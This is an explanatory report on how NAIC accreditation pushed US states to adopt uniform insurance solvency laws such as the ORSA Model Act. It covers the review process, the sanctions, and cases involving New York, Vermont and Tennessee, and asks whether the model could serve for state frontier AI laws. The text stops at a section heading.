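# NAIC accreditation and the uniform adoption of state insurance laws, and whether it could work for state frontier AI laws

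## State insurance regulation, model laws and the NAIC

In the United States, the states regulate insurance. Each state has its own insurance statutes and insurance department, whose head (usually called the commissioner) licenses companies, reviews their rates and policy forms, and checks that they can pay claims. An insurer may sell in all fifty states, but it has only one legal domicile, or home state, whose department leads the supervision of its solvency. The commissioners coordinate through a private association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC drafts laws for state legislatures to enact, and since 1990 it has accredited state insurance departments that meet its standards for supervising solvency.

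Nearly every state has enacted an NAIC model law that requires large insurers to assess their own risks and solvency each year. The usual explanation is that the NAIC made the law a condition of accreditation, which no state wanted to lose. If that is right, the arrangement might be worth copying in other fields where states legislate separately, such as frontier AI (the most capable AI models). California, New York and Illinois have each imposed their own duties on frontier AI developers.

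### Why the states supervise insurers

New Hampshire created the first board of insurance commissioners in 1851, and by 1919 thirty-six states had independent agencies to regulate insurance, according to *State Solvency Regulation of Property-Casualty and Life Insurance Companies* (McCray 1992), a study for a federal advisory commission on intergovernmental relations. The constitutional basis for state regulation came from *Paul v. Virginia* (1869). Samuel Paul had sold policies in Virginia for several New York companies without posting the bond that Virginia required of out-of-state insurers, and the state fined him $50. He argued that the law burdened interstate commerce, which the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate. The Supreme Court held that an insurance policy is a local contract, not an article of commerce. The ruling left the states free to regulate insurance and kept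 Congress out. As late as 1906, the judiciary committees of both houses concluded that Congress had no power over the business.

In 1944 the Supreme Court reversed itself and held that insurance was commerce. A grand jury had indicted the South-Eastern Underwriters Association, a group of some 200 fire insurers, for fixing premium rates across six southern states. The association argued that antitrust law could not apply to insurance because insurance was not commerce. Justice Robert Jackson warned in dissent that the whole legal basis of state supervision and taxation of insurance would need rethinking, and within a year insurers had challenged premium taxes in 11 states.

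The states wanted their powers and revenue back. According to NAIC's *McCarran-Ferguson Act*, the NAIC proposed the bill that Senators Pat McCarran and Homer Ferguson sponsored, and an amended version became law in March 1945. The Act declares state regulation of insurance to be in the public interest. It also prevents federal law from accidentally overriding state insurance law, because a federal statute displaces state insurance law only if the statute specifically relates to the business of insurance. State control of insurance therefore depends on an act of Congress, which Congress can repeal.

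### Why weak supervision in one state harms the others

An insurer may be domiciled in one state and sell in thirty. The home state's department examines its books and decides when to step in, while the other twenty-nine concentrate on their own domestic companies and rely on the home state to act. If the home state is slow, the insurer goes on selling policies in all thirty. If the insurer then fails, a guaranty fund in each state pays the policyholders who live there, up to a limit, with money it raises by levying the surviving insurers in that state.

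Most of the cost of an insurer's failure therefore falls outside its home state. *Property and Casualty Insurance*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, examined two failed insurers that had claims against them in more than 30 states. Through 1987, the states had levied other insurers over $233 million and $221 million to cover the two failures. McCray concluded that guaranty funds weaken the home state's reason to supervise well because they spare it the full cost of a failure.

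*Insurance Regulation* (Fogel 1991), a senior GAO official's testimony to a House subcommittee, described how uneven state supervision was. The minimum surplus for a life insurer ranged from $200,000 in Colorado to $2 million in Connecticut. Regulators told GAO that, for 71 percent of 122 failed property and casualty insurers, the state first took formal action only after the company had become insolvent. In 36 cases, the company sold more insurance after regulators had identified its problems.

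These findings are consistent with McCray's account of weak incentives but do not prove it. GAO attributed the delays to late and inaccurate data from insurers and to vague legal definitions of a troubled company, and either would slow even a department with strong incentives to act. The harm to other states is the same whatever the cause. As Fogel put it, without uniform solvency laws, the state system is only as strong as its weakest link.

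### The NAIC and its model laws

State insurance commissioners founded the NAIC in 1871, two years after *Paul v. Virginia*. Its members are the insurance regulators of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five US territories, according to GAO's *National Association of Insurance Commissioners* (2026). The NAIC is a private, tax-exempt organisation with an executive committee, eight standing committees and a paid staff, and its bylaws bar serving regulators from becoming chief executive. Only members vote, but insurers, consumer groups and state legislators can comment on drafts, and five of the six outside groups GAO interviewed said they had done so. The industry supplies most of the NAIC's money. About 94 percent of its 2024 revenue came from fees insurers paid to file data and from payments for its data and systems.

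A model law is a text that the NAIC drafts for state legislatures to enact. A committee writes it, takes comments and puts it to a vote, and the commissioners then take it to their legislatures. Congressional Research Service (2025) calls enactment "a lengthy and uncertain process". A model binds no insurer or state until a legislature passes it and the governor signs it, because Congress left insurance to the states and the states have given the NAIC no governmental power. A legislature may also change the text. By 1991 every state had a guaranty fund for property and casualty claims, most of them patterned on the NAIC's model, but Fogel still found that some funds protected policyholders noticeably less than others. The NAIC had by then proposed about 200 model laws and regulations, and he judged that it had only limited success in getting states to adopt them.

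Model laws are one of several ways to get the same rule in many states. The Uniform Law Commission, a body of state-appointed lawyers, drafts uniform acts and asks legislatures to enact them with as few changes as possible. Like a model law, a uniform act has no force until a state enacts it, and the commission has no accreditation programme to encourage states to do so.

An interstate compact is a contract between states, which each state's legislature enacts. It can create a joint agency with power to make rules. A member state cannot change the terms alone, and some compacts need the consent of Congress.

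Congress can preempt state law by statute without any state's agreement. It may set a minimum and leave stricter state laws standing (floor preemption), or bar states from adding their own requirements (ceiling preemption).

### What an ORSA is

An Own Risk and Solvency Assessment, or ORSA, is an insurer's confidential assessment of the risks in its current business plan and of whether its capital covers them. The NAIC created it after the 2008 financial crisis, when losses in a non-insurance arm of the insurance group AIG exposed how little regulators knew about risk across a whole group. Under the NAIC's *Risk Management and Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Model Act* (2012), or ORSA Model Act, an insurer must carry out an ORSA at least once a year and again whenever its risks change significantly. The insurer considers how it would fare under stresses such as bad underwriting, defaulting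 borrowers, falling markets or a shortage of cash, and compares the capital it would need with the capital it has. It then gives regulators a summary report signed by a responsible executive. An insurer is exempt only if it takes in less than $500 million a year in premiums and its group takes in less than $1 billion, so the law still covers a small insurer inside a large group. The NAIC's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment* estimates that regulators receive about 300 reports a year. The public cannot see them, and private litigants cannot obtain them from the regulator. The Act contains little about method and refers insurers to a guidance manual that the NAIC writes and amends, with each amendment taking effect the following 1 January. Where a state has enacted that wording, this incorporation by reference lets the NAIC change what insurers must do without a new vote in the legislature.

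### How accreditation began

Insurers failed far more often in the 1980s than in the decade before. By Fogel's count, regulators liquidated about six property and casualty insurers a year from 1970 to 1983 and 24 a year from 1984 to 1989. Liquidations of life and health insurers rose from about five a year to about 19. GAO described Mission and Transit, two of the casualty companies, as the largest and most expensive failures up to then.

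In May 1988 Congress opened an inquiry. The NAIC began work on an accreditation programme that September, according to its *Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation Program* (2026). In the same month the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations held two days of hearings on the collapse of the insurers Mission and Integrity, recorded in *Insurance company failures* (1989). The NAIC adopted its Financial Regulation Standards in June 1989. They named 16 model laws and regulations that a state should have and set requirements for staffing and for how a department works. In June 1990 the NAIC added a formal certification programme, under which outside reviewers check a department against the standards and a committee of commissioners decides whether to accredit it.

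The subcommittee, under Representative John Dingell, published its findings as *Failed promises* (1990). The report blamed the failures on poor management and fraud combined with ineffective state regulation, according to the Cato Institute's *Policyholder Runs, Life Insurance Company Failures, and Insurance Solvency Regulation*. The NAIC now credits "a congressional report" with prompting accreditation. If it means *Failed promises*, the dates do not quite fit, because the standards date from mid-1989. The inquiry and hearings more likely prompted accreditation.

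Pressure from Washington continued after the accreditation programme started. In 1991 Senator Howard Metzenbaum introduced a bill under which a federal commission, rather than the NAIC, would certify state insurance departments. It would have barred uncertified states from licensing insurers that did business across state lines. In 1992 Dingell proposed letting insurers choose a federal licence instead of state ones. Neither proposal displaced state regulation, and McCray observed that congressional investigations had often pushed states to tighten their own rules. In a study for a commission whose members included governors, mayors, state legislators and members of Congress, she advised against a federal takeover, noting that federal supervision had not prevented the savings and loan collapse, which had cost taxpayers over $500 billion.

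GAO expected accreditation to fail. Fogel told the House in May 1991 that many of the standards were too vague to produce uniformity. He also said that commissioners who voted on one another's accreditation could trade favours, though GAO had no evidence that any had. His main objection was that the NAIC could not compel anyone. Even if every state gave it some authority, any legislature could take that authority back, so the NAIC would always "regulate at the pleasure of those it regulates".

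Fogel's doubts had some early support, since only 13 states were ready for accreditation by August 1992. GAO itself reported that all 50 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands were accredited by March 2026. Fogel was wrong about whether states would join, but full membership does not settle his doubt about whether the standards make supervision uniform in practice.

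### The argument for copying accreditation

The NAIC has no power over state legislatures, yet it appears to have got nearly all of them to pass the same statute. The case for trying something similar with state frontier AI laws rests on five premises. The first two concern what happened in insurance, and if either is false, the insurance example offers much less to copy.

1. Accreditation caused the near-uniform adoption of the ORSA Model Act. It is not enough that adoption came after the NAIC announced the requirement, because states might have passed the law anyway.
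2. Accreditation had this effect because losing it is costly, either to the state or to the insurers domiciled there, who would then lobby the legislature to conform.
3. The arrangement is legitimate. A private association of regulators sets terms for elected legislatures and, through its manuals, can alter legal duties after the legislatures have voted.
4. State frontier AI laws, such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, differ enough to need ordering.
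5. Someone could attach a comparable cost to a state that stays out of line on AI. In insurance the cost depends on each company having a home state whose supervision the other states agree to trust, so an AI version would need that kind of reliance or a substitute for it.

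## How NAIC accreditation works

The NAIC accredits a state insurance department only if the state's legislature has passed certain statutes, among other conditions. Accreditation lasts five years at a time, subject to yearly checks. Other states can accept an accredited department's examination of an insurer instead of sending their own examiners.

### The four parts of the standards

The NAIC divides its accreditation standards into four parts. Part A lists the laws and regulations a state should have. It contains 22 standards for ordinary insurers, including the power to examine a company's books, a minimum capital requirement, and a rule that a property and liability insurer may risk no more than 10 percent of its capital and surplus on any single exposure. Standard 20 is the ORSA Model Act. A separate list of 18 standards covers risk retention groups (liability insurers owned by their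 policyholders) and omits the ORSA Model Act.

Part B covers how a department analyses insurers' finances, examines insurers and handles those in trouble. Staff should look first at the companies most likely to have problems and report serious findings promptly to the commissioner, who must act or show why no action was necessary. Departments should generally follow the NAIC's handbooks, but the NAIC accepts that complete standardisation "may not be practical or desirable", because states differ in their staff and in the insurers they supervise.

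Part C covers staffing, including training, minimum qualifications and the use of contractors. Part D covers a department's decisions on licensing new insurers, letting existing insurers move their legal home to the state, and approving changes in an insurer's ownership. According to the accreditation committee's page on the NAIC site, reviewers do not consider Part C when they recommend a department's accreditation status, and Part D could not affect that status before January 2022.

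Part A applies only to a state's own insurers that also do business elsewhere, for example by holding a licence in a second state or by reinsuring risks in two or more. Accreditation therefore doesn't restrict the solvency laws a state writes for companies that operate only within its borders. Part A also excludes title insurers and most captives, which are insurers that a parent company sets up mainly to cover its own risks. It requires only capital rules for health maintenance organisations and similar bodies. Part B covers nearly every kind of multi-state insurer, but the only captives it includes are risk retention groups.

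### How closely a state's law must follow the model

Under standard 20, state law should contain the ORSA Model Act or "a substantially similar law". The state's law must contain the model's significant elements but need not copy its wording. The NAIC group that proposes a standard recommends which provisions should count as significant, and a department under review must cite the state law that satisfies each one. Part A's general rule lets a state comply by statute, regulation or an administrative practice that rests on the commissioner's existing powers. Standard 20 mentions only state law, whereas the next standard, on corporate governance, allows for "statute and/or regulation", which suggests that standard 20 requires legislation.

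The significant elements can be looser than the model law. In 2020 the NAIC revised its model law on insurance groups to require a group capital calculation, which helps regulators judge the solvency of a whole group. The model let a commissioner exempt a group only after the group had filed the calculation at least once. Commenters objected to the burden, and the accreditation committee left the one-time filing out of the significant elements. An NAIC lawyer, Dan Schelp, told the committee that states could still require it because accreditation standards are minimums, according to the August 2023 minutes in NAIC's *Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation (F) Committee* (2024). Accreditation therefore works like floor preemption, and an insurer operating in many states may still face stricter rules in some of them.

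Some standards are less strict. Standard 17 covers managing general agents, to whom insurers delegate work such as writing policies. A state must show "evidence of a regulatory framework, such as that contained in" the NAIC's model act, or similar provisions. A state is exempt if it can show that it has no such agents or does not allow them. The same looser test applies to guaranty funds, so accreditation does not require states to remove the differences between funds that Fogel found in 1991.

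Federal law pushed the states towards a stricter test for reinsurance. The Dodd-Frank Act allows federal preemption of state reinsurance rules that are not "consistent" with an international agreement on reinsurance. The NAIC adopted its 2019 reinsurance revisions as a "substantially similar" standard, but warned that "consistent" might require more and urged states to enact the models almost verbatim.

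### A review, step by step

Each accredited state insurance department has a full review every five years. About a year before, the NAIC does a lighter review of the department's financial analysis and examinations, which gives the department time to fix problems.

NAIC staff then propose a review team, and the state can object to individual members. The NAIC's *Accreditation Program Manual* recommends three reviewers for a state with up to 20 multi-state insurers, rising to eight for a state with more than 100. Reviewers need at least seven years' experience in insurer solvency and may not currently work for an insurance department or an insurer. Anyone who has ever worked full-time for the department under review has a conflict of interest. The NAIC pays the reviewers by the hour.

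The department completes a self-evaluation guide. For Part A, it lists the state laws that satisfy each significant element. It also lists its multi-state insurers, the dates staff finished analysing each one, and every insurer that has been in serious financial trouble in the past five years, with the date the department recognised the problem.

An NAIC lawyer compares the state's laws with Part A and writes a report. According to the manual, each standard is "generally assessed on a pass/fail basis". The lawyer can record exceptions, for instance where a state has no insurers of the kind a standard covers, and the state's insurance department must answer them in writing.

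Meanwhile, the team leader chooses files for the reviewers to read, typically two financial analyses and one examination for each reviewer. The selection should include files on a troubled insurer and an insolvent one if the state has them. At least two senior officials sign a statement that nobody has altered the files since the department learned which ones were chosen.

The site visit lasts three to five days. Reviewers interview staff and the commissioner and check whether the department identified troubled insurers when it should have and followed up properly. Late action was the weakness GAO had documented in 1991. The team then chooses between two recommendations for each of four areas: financial analysis, examinations, department procedures, and the licensing decisions in Part D. Recommendation A means other states should be able to rely on the department's work and the yearly checks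 are enough follow-up. Recommendation B means the team could not give Recommendation A and must explain why. It is not a recommendation that the committee refuse accreditation.

For ORSA, the lawyer checks that the state has the law, and the visiting team can check whether the department reads the reports on time. Belfi and Yanacheak (2018) warned in their memo *ORSA Review Timelines* that the reports are often long and technical. Many go to the few departments that lead the supervision of large groups, and many arrive in the last quarter of the year. They proposed that the lead state analyse a group's report within 120 days and the home state analyse a single insurer's within 180. Both deadlines became part of the guidelines for reviewers on 1 January 2020.

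The accreditation committee, made up of 15 state insurance regulators in 2026, decides whether to accredit a state at one of the NAIC's national meetings, in a session open only to regulators. It reads the legal and site-visit reports and questions the state's representatives, who then leave. It may reject the site-visit team's recommendation but must base its reasons on the standards. North Dakota's review followed the usual sequence. A team visited Bismarck in September 2022, and the committee voted unanimously that winter to renew the state's accreditation (Insurance Journal 2022).

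After outsiders inspect a state's insurance department, a committee of its peers decides whether to accredit it. Fogel was concerned in 1991 about peers making this decision. In August 2023 the committee renewed South Dakota's accreditation while the state's insurance director sat on it. The public minutes don't include the vote count or the names of any members who abstained.

Between full reviews, the department sends the NAIC an updated self-evaluation guide every year. NAIC staff summarise it for the committee, which can act on a new problem before the next full review.

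### Probation, suspension, revocation and appeals

The committee has several choices short of withdrawing accreditation. It can renew a state's accreditation without conditions, or renew it and have NAIC staff monitor a problem, have the state report on the problem regularly, or send a team back for another review. It can also put the state on probation. The state then remains accredited under conditions that the committee sets out in a letter, and it cannot appeal.

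A state can appeal a suspension or revocation to a hearing panel, and it stays fully accredited until the panel decides. The NAIC should announce the suspension or revocation only after the panel has upheld it or the state has not appealed in time. If the committee turns down an unaccredited department, the department has 15 days to withdraw, appeal, or ask the committee to wait while the legislature acts.

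When a state lacks a required law, the committee can ask for a corrective action plan. In the plan, the department must explain why the state did not adopt the law, when it expects the state to adopt it, what opposition it expects, and how it is protecting policyholders in the meantime. Accepting a plan does not change the state's accreditation status, and the committee may take no further action if the state solves the problem in time. The committee can also go straight to probation, suspension or revocation when policyholders in other states need protection.

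A state does not automatically lose accreditation when its legislature misses a deadline. The committee usually decides in private how much delay to tolerate, so outsiders cannot easily judge how strictly it would treat a state that lacks a required statute.

### How a model law becomes an accreditation standard

When the NAIC adopts a model law, it does not automatically require accredited states to enact it. A separate procedure, which the NAIC revised in 1998, decides that. Any proposed change to the standards must come with five supporting statements:

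1. how the standard bears directly on solvency, and why it belongs in the programme;
2. why every jurisdiction might want to adopt it;
3. how many jurisdictions have already adopted it or something similar, and what their experience has been;
4. which provisions a state would need, including whether the test should be "substantially similar" or "regulatory framework", and, for the stricter test, which elements are significant;
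5. what it would cost insurers and insurance departments, if anyone can reasonably estimate that.

Some states may therefore have passed a law before the NAIC decides to require it.

The committee discusses the proposal at the NAIC's spring meeting and hears public testimony in the summer. It also invites comments from national associations of governors and state legislators, though neither group has a vote. In the fall, the executive committee and the full membership vote on whether to begin a one-year exposure period the following 1 January, during which interested parties can assess the proposal.

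After the exposure period, the committee reviews the proposal in the spring and holds a public hearing in the summer. The committee must then approve the standard by a 60 percent vote, as must the executive committee and the full membership in the fall. The NAIC has 56 members, so if all of them vote, 34 can adopt a standard that also applies to the other 22. The standard takes effect two years after the 1 January following adoption.

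The NAIC adopted the ORSA Model Act on 6 September 2012, according to its *ORSA GM 2025* (2025), a survey about the Act's guidance manual. The table applies the ordinary timetable to that date and compares the resulting dates with those for the group capital calculation.

| Step | Ordinary timetable from September 2012 | Group capital calculation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NAIC adopts the model or its revisions | September 2012 | December 2020 |
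| Discussion, testimony and first vote | 2013 | 2021 |
| One-year exposure | 2014 | 2022 |
| Accreditation committee's 60 percent vote | Summer 2015 | August 2023 |
| Full membership's 60 percent vote | Fall 2015 | Fall 2023 |
| Standard takes effect | 1 January 2018 | 1 January 2026 |

The timetable therefore gives 1 January 2018, the date usually cited for the ORSA requirement. This suggests that the NAIC used its ordinary procedure for ORSA, although the dates between 2013 and 2015 are calculated, not taken from records of votes. The NAIC's list of changes since 2020 is also consistent with the 2018 date, because it includes the deadlines for analysing ORSA reports but not the ORSA law itself, so the law must have become a standard earlier. On the same timetable, a model the NAIC adopted or revised in 2014 should take effect in January 2020, and two sets of 2014 revisions did.

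The NAIC does not always follow its ordinary timetable. The 2009 revisions to its law on insurers' reserves became an accreditation standard only in 2020. The 2019 reinsurance revisions became one after only about three years, on 1 September 2022, which was also the deadline for federal decisions on preempting state reinsurance law.

The committee can vote by a three-fourths majority to propose waiving the timetable, which takes 12 votes if all 15 members take part. It must explain the urgency and summarise the positions of interested parties. The executive committee and the full membership must still approve the change by a 60 percent vote.

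### How a manual changes a standard

Changes to Parts B, C and D, and to the NAIC manuals that the standards incorporate by reference, need no waiting period. Under Standard 3, for example, insurers should follow the 2001 version of the NAIC's accounting manual and all later revisions that the accreditation committee adopts. The committee can therefore change what the standard requires without changing its wording.

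Each spring the committee considers the previous year's changes to six publications on accounting, financial statements, examinations, capital formulas, investments and reserves. The group responsible for each publication tells the committee whether its changes are "significant" or "insignificant" for accreditation. In March 2026 the groups judged all the 2025 changes insignificant, and the committee unanimously adopted them with immediate effect, according to NAIC's *Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation (F) Committee* (2026).

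Changes labeled insignificant can still affect insurers. According to NAIC papers from 2024, the accounting group gave that label to all its changes for 2023, including one that merely replaced "percent" with "%" and another that required insurers to disclose more about interest they had earned but not yet received. The body that drafts the changes also makes the initial judgement about their importance, which adds to the constitutional question of whether legislatures may leave such decisions to a private association.

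The ORSA guidance manual is not one of the six publications, so its amendments do not go through this yearly vote.

### Recent additions and the limits of the programme

The group capital calculation became part of the standards on 1 January 2026. The same revisions added a liquidity stress test, which regulators use to watch for risks to the wider financial system. Risk retention groups are exempt from the stress test but not from the group capital calculation.

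In late 2024 the committee appointed the Accreditation Scope and Alignment Working Group, according to NAIC (2025). The group had to find out whether any multi-state companies or activities fell outside the programme and to compare how states regulate the companies inside it. It finished the comparison, but discussions about changing the programme's scope stalled. The committee disbanded the group on 12 August 2026 because agreement was unlikely, according to NAIC's *Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation (F) Committee August 12, 2026, Minutes* (2026). Part A still excludes most captives and title insurers, including those that operate in many states.

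## What a state loses without accreditation

The NAIC cannot fine a state or stop its insurers from doing business, so any harm from losing accreditation must come from other states. The second premise of the argument for copying accreditation depends on that harm. It comes mainly through other states' examination laws, which can subject insurers based in an unaccredited state to repeated examinations. Those insurers then have a reason to lobby their own legislature.

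### The examination rule

Under the NAIC's *Model Law on Examinations* (1999), a commissioner must examine every insurer licensed in the state at least once every five years. For an insurer based elsewhere, the commissioner may accept the home state's examination report instead. Since 1 January 1994, the commissioner may do so only if the home state's department was accredited at the time of the examination, an accredited department supervised the examination, or an examiner from an accredited department took part, reviewed the work and swore that it met their own department's standards.

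To become accredited, a state must have the NAIC's *Model Law on Examinations* or a substantially similar law. Mississippi enacted its version in 1992 and Massachusetts in 1993, according to the state-by-state list in the NAIC's 2019 publication of the model law. The Code of Maryland Regulations (31.04.01.02) has the same 1994 cut-off. Each newly accredited state must stop accepting most examination reports from unaccredited departments, so staying out becomes a greater disadvantage as membership grows. Thirty-two states were accredited by December 1993, and all 50 are now. Randall's *Insurance Regulation in the United States* (1999), a law review history of the NAIC, says that an accredited state that accepted a non-conforming report could presumably lose its own accreditation.

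The NAIC's representatives told a House committee that they did "not view these standards as voluntary" and that the state departments had devised sanctions based on their own legal powers. Fogel testified for GAO in June 1993 that the rule would not penalise an unaccredited state directly. The NAIC expected insurers to lobby their home states for accreditation to avoid multiple examinations. Until the rule took effect, he said, the only penalty was peer pressure.

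Washington State's senators were considering an accreditation bill when 19 states were accredited. According to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report*, accredited states might re-examine insurers from unaccredited states or refuse them authority to sell insurance. This goes further than the model law's rule, which covers only examination reports. A commissioner who wanted to refuse a licence would have to rely on other powers.

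### What the rule could cost an insurer

Suppose an insurer holds licences in 30 states, and its home state loses accreditation while the other 29 keep theirs. Suppose also that the insurer pays for its examinations, that each costs $200,000, and that bringing in one examiner from an accredited state costs $20,000. Both prices are invented.

| What the other 29 states do | Examinations in five years | Cost to the insurer |
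| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept the home state's report, as they would if it were accredited | 1 | $200,000 |
| Each examine the insurer separately | 30 | $6,000,000 |
| All rely on a second examination led by an accredited department | 2 | $400,000 |
| Accept the home state's report because an accredited state's examiner took part | 1 | $220,000 |

In the worst case, the insurer pays an extra $5.8 million over five years, or $1.16 million a year. That is about 0.1 percent of premiums for an insurer that collects $1 billion a year and 2.3 percent for one that collects $50 million, although examining a smaller company would probably cost less. If the other states use the exception, the extra cost falls to $20,000.

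The insurer's reason to lobby therefore depends on what other commissioners do and on what the missing law would cost it, since it may prefer extra examinations to a law it dislikes. Insurers that sell only in the home state pay nothing extra whatever other commissioners do, so they have no reason to lobby.

The exception was easy to use because regulators from neighbouring states already examined large insurers jointly, and by 1994 such a team would usually include someone from an accredited state. Some unaccredited states also scheduled examinations just before the deadline, which put off any penalty for another year. Randall quotes Jeffrey Johnson, a former Vermont commissioner, who called the sanctions "window-dressing".

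### Domicile, reputation and federal takeover

In a brief for state legislators, NAIC (2018) also warned that a state without accreditation might lose domiciled insurers and that its insurance department's reputation would suffer. It called accreditation "a key defense against federal encroachment".

An insurer can avoid repeated examinations by moving its legal home to an accredited state. Randall describes such moves as a threat to the old home state's tax revenue and jobs, which would worry even legislators who care little about insurance. But critics at the time considered the moves theoretical, and an insurer would have to weigh the expense of moving against repeated examinations that one visiting examiner could make unnecessary.

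There is better evidence that reputation mattered. In January 1993 the NAIC asked GAO not to identify individual states when it discussed their review documents, because public disclosure would embarrass them and could discourage participation. The NAIC had already announced full accreditation for Iowa, Texas, North Dakota and Minnesota without disclosing that each had to pass another full on-site review within a year. Under the NAIC's current rules, a state that is put on probation but keeps its accreditation still receives public recognition at the national meeting. Outsiders therefore cannot count probations, and a department's reputation suffers only once its accreditation is publicly suspended.

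Reputation may also explain why some states complied before the examination rule took effect. Florida adopted required regulations by emergency rulemaking only weeks before its 1990 review and won accreditation that December, when no penalty applied. By June 1993 the NAIC had accredited 19 states, though some of them may have been anticipating the 1994 rule.

Federal takeover is a different kind of loss because it would affect every state at once. A legislature has little reason to pass a law it dislikes to protect the other 49 states unless it thinks its own refusal would provoke Congress. That was plausible in the early 1990s. Randall argues that the threat ended with the 1994 elections, when Republicans won Congress and Dingell lost his committee chairmanship. Metzenbaum did not seek re-election.

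The NAIC loosened its accreditation requirements at about the same time. It extended the deadline for eight standards in 1995 and extended deadlines again in 1996. It also began to accept an established departmental practice in place of a law or regulation if the practice met a standard's objective. Several unaccredited departments then qualified. Randall attributes these changes both to the fading threat of federal intervention and to protests from insurers and legislators. If she is right, states had been complying partly out of fear of Congress, and the examination rule was not enough to hold them to the original standards.

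### The reinsurance provision in the Dodd-Frank Act

Accreditation has also had an effect under federal law since July 2011. Insurers often pay a reinsurer to take on part of their risk. "Credit for reinsurance" lets an insurer subtract the reinsurer's share from the liabilities it reports to regulators. Without the credit, the insurer's reported finances look weaker and it may need more capital.

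Under section 8221 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, if an insurer's home state is accredited and allows it credit for reinsurance, no other state may deny that credit. Section 8222 gives an accredited home state sole responsibility for regulating a reinsurer's solvency, and other states may not require financial information beyond what the reinsurer files at home.

Suppose an insurer has assets of $520 million and owes $500 million to policyholders, of which a reinsurer has agreed to cover $100 million. Its surplus is $120 million with credit for the reinsurance and $20 million without it. If its home state is accredited and allows the credit, the other states must accept the higher figure. If the home state loses accreditation, each of them may be free to apply its own rules and refuse the credit. Section 8221 has no exception that a visiting examiner could satisfy, so for an insurer that relies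 heavily on reinsurance, losing this protection could be more serious than facing extra examinations.

A home state can also qualify without accreditation if it has "financial solvency requirements substantially similar to the requirements necessary for NAIC accreditation". Section 922.6 of California's Insurance Code repeats both routes, whereas NAIC (2019) mentioned only accreditation when it summarised what the Act lets home states do. A state that lost accreditation because its department performed badly could argue that its laws still met the test, but a state that had refused to pass a required statute would have a weaker argument. Section 8221 does not specify who decides whether a state qualifies, so a dispute might end up in court.

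Some federal protections would remain if a state lost accreditation. Section 8221 also stops other states from overriding arbitration clauses in reinsurance contracts or requiring that their own law govern those contracts, whether or not the home state is accredited.

### New York, 1993 to 2009

New York provides the longest test of these costs. The NAIC accredited its insurance department in December 1990 and suspended the accreditation on 6 March 1993, because the legislature had missed a 31 December 1992 deadline to pass two model laws, one on managing general agents and the other on reinsurance intermediaries. Guy Velella, who chaired the state Senate's insurance committee, had delayed both bills there, arguing that the NAIC was usurping the state's sovereignty by telling its legislature what to pass.

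The NAIC told Congress that New York had "an excellent department" and said that suspending the state's accreditation proved how seriously the NAIC took its standards.

At the same meeting, the accreditation committee also considered withdrawing accreditation from Florida and Wisconsin but decided against it. GAO could not establish why, because the NAIC did not let it attend and kept no minutes. According to Jon Harkavy in ThinkAdvisor, Texas had also failed to pass a required law, but it kept its accreditation after its commissioner, Robert Hunter, assured the committee that he would seek the law in the next legislative session. Harkavy, a lawyer for a risk-management company, was arguing that accreditation is an illegal boycott, so he had reason to choose an unflattering comparison. Still, the outcomes are consistent with the committee tolerating delay but not open refusal.

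Velella introduced a bill that would have let New York retaliate against any state that enforced the sanctions against New York, and he hinted that the state might stop contributing to the NAIC. He said New York spent $1 million on NAIC activities. David Walsh, the NAIC's president, replied that the insurance department had paid $117,000 in 1993 and received services worth about $1.2 million. In 1995 Velella asked the Justice Department to investigate the NAIC under antitrust law.

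From January 1994, the sanction should have begun pushing New York's insurers to lobby the legislature. Randall's account of the dispute mentions no accredited state that re-examined a New York insurer, no insurer that moved away, and no New York insurer that lobbied for the two laws. The omission is weak evidence that none of this happened, since routine examinations seldom make news. Some of the largest US insurers were instead putting pressure on the NAIC. State Farm refused to pay increased NAIC fees from 1992, and many other companies withheld theirs, complaining that the NAIC was spending the money on work unrelated to solvency.

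In 1996 the NAIC subcommittee responsible for the standards voted to drop the two laws that had cost New York its accreditation, along with four other models, as irrelevant to solvency. The executive committee reinstated those two. They remain in the standards today, but under the looser "regulatory framework" test.

By then New York also lacked a statute on risk-based capital, which sets the minimum capital an insurer must hold according to the risks it takes. Eric Dinallo, the state's superintendent of insurance, called this a key reason New York was unaccredited, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2009). The legislature passed the statute in 2008, and the NAIC accredited the department in September 2009. PropertyCasualty360 reported that New York had gone 19 years without accreditation, but GAO's records show that the state was accredited from 1990 to 1993, so the lapse lasted about 16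 and a half years.

James Wrynn, Dinallo's successor, described New York's return as a commitment to protecting policyholders, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Earns Accreditation by Insurance Commissioners' Group* (2009). Nobody seems to have presented it as a rescue for insurers. In PropertyCasualty360's view, New York's absence had undermined the goal of national uniformity, "at least in terms of perception". This hurt the NAIC more than New York. The state has since stayed in the programme, and the committee voted to accredit it again in autumn 2024 (NAIC, 2024).

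### Vermont and Tennessee

Vermont was still unaccredited in 1995 because it regulated risk retention groups as captives, while the NAIC wanted states to treat them as ordinary property and casualty insurers. Two associations representing those companies had threatened to sue, arguing that a 1986 federal law barred the NAIC from regulating the groups' solvency. The NAIC suspended its requirement, which allowed Vermont to win accreditation in September 1995. A Vermont law that took effect the next year requires the NAIC to report on its activities to the state legislature.

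In October 1991 the NAIC ruled that states must adopt, word for word, its limit on the dividends an insurer can pay its parent company without a regulator's approval. By April 1993, 29 states did not comply, including 11 that were already accredited. After protests from insurers, regulators and legislators, the NAIC reversed the ruling and accepted eight alternatives. It was practical for the NAIC to suspend one state, but suspending all 11 would have removed most of the programme's members.

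Tennessee lost its accreditation over the quality of its supervision. Martin Frankel, a financier, allegedly looted several insurers, including Tennessee's Franklin American Life, in a $200 million fraud that went undetected for about eight years. The NAIC suspended Tennessee's accreditation in March 2000, according to GAO's *Insurance Regulation: The NAIC Accreditation Program Can Be Improved* (2001). The state's insurance department averaged 2.98 on financial analysis and needed 3.0 to pass. The NAIC restored the accreditation in September 2000, after another team visited. Mississippi, where three of the insurers were based, kept its accreditation.

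Six months is short compared with New York's sixteen years, but the two states had different problems. Tennessee's department could improve its own work, while New York's needed the legislature to act.

### Whether a large state can bear the cost more easily

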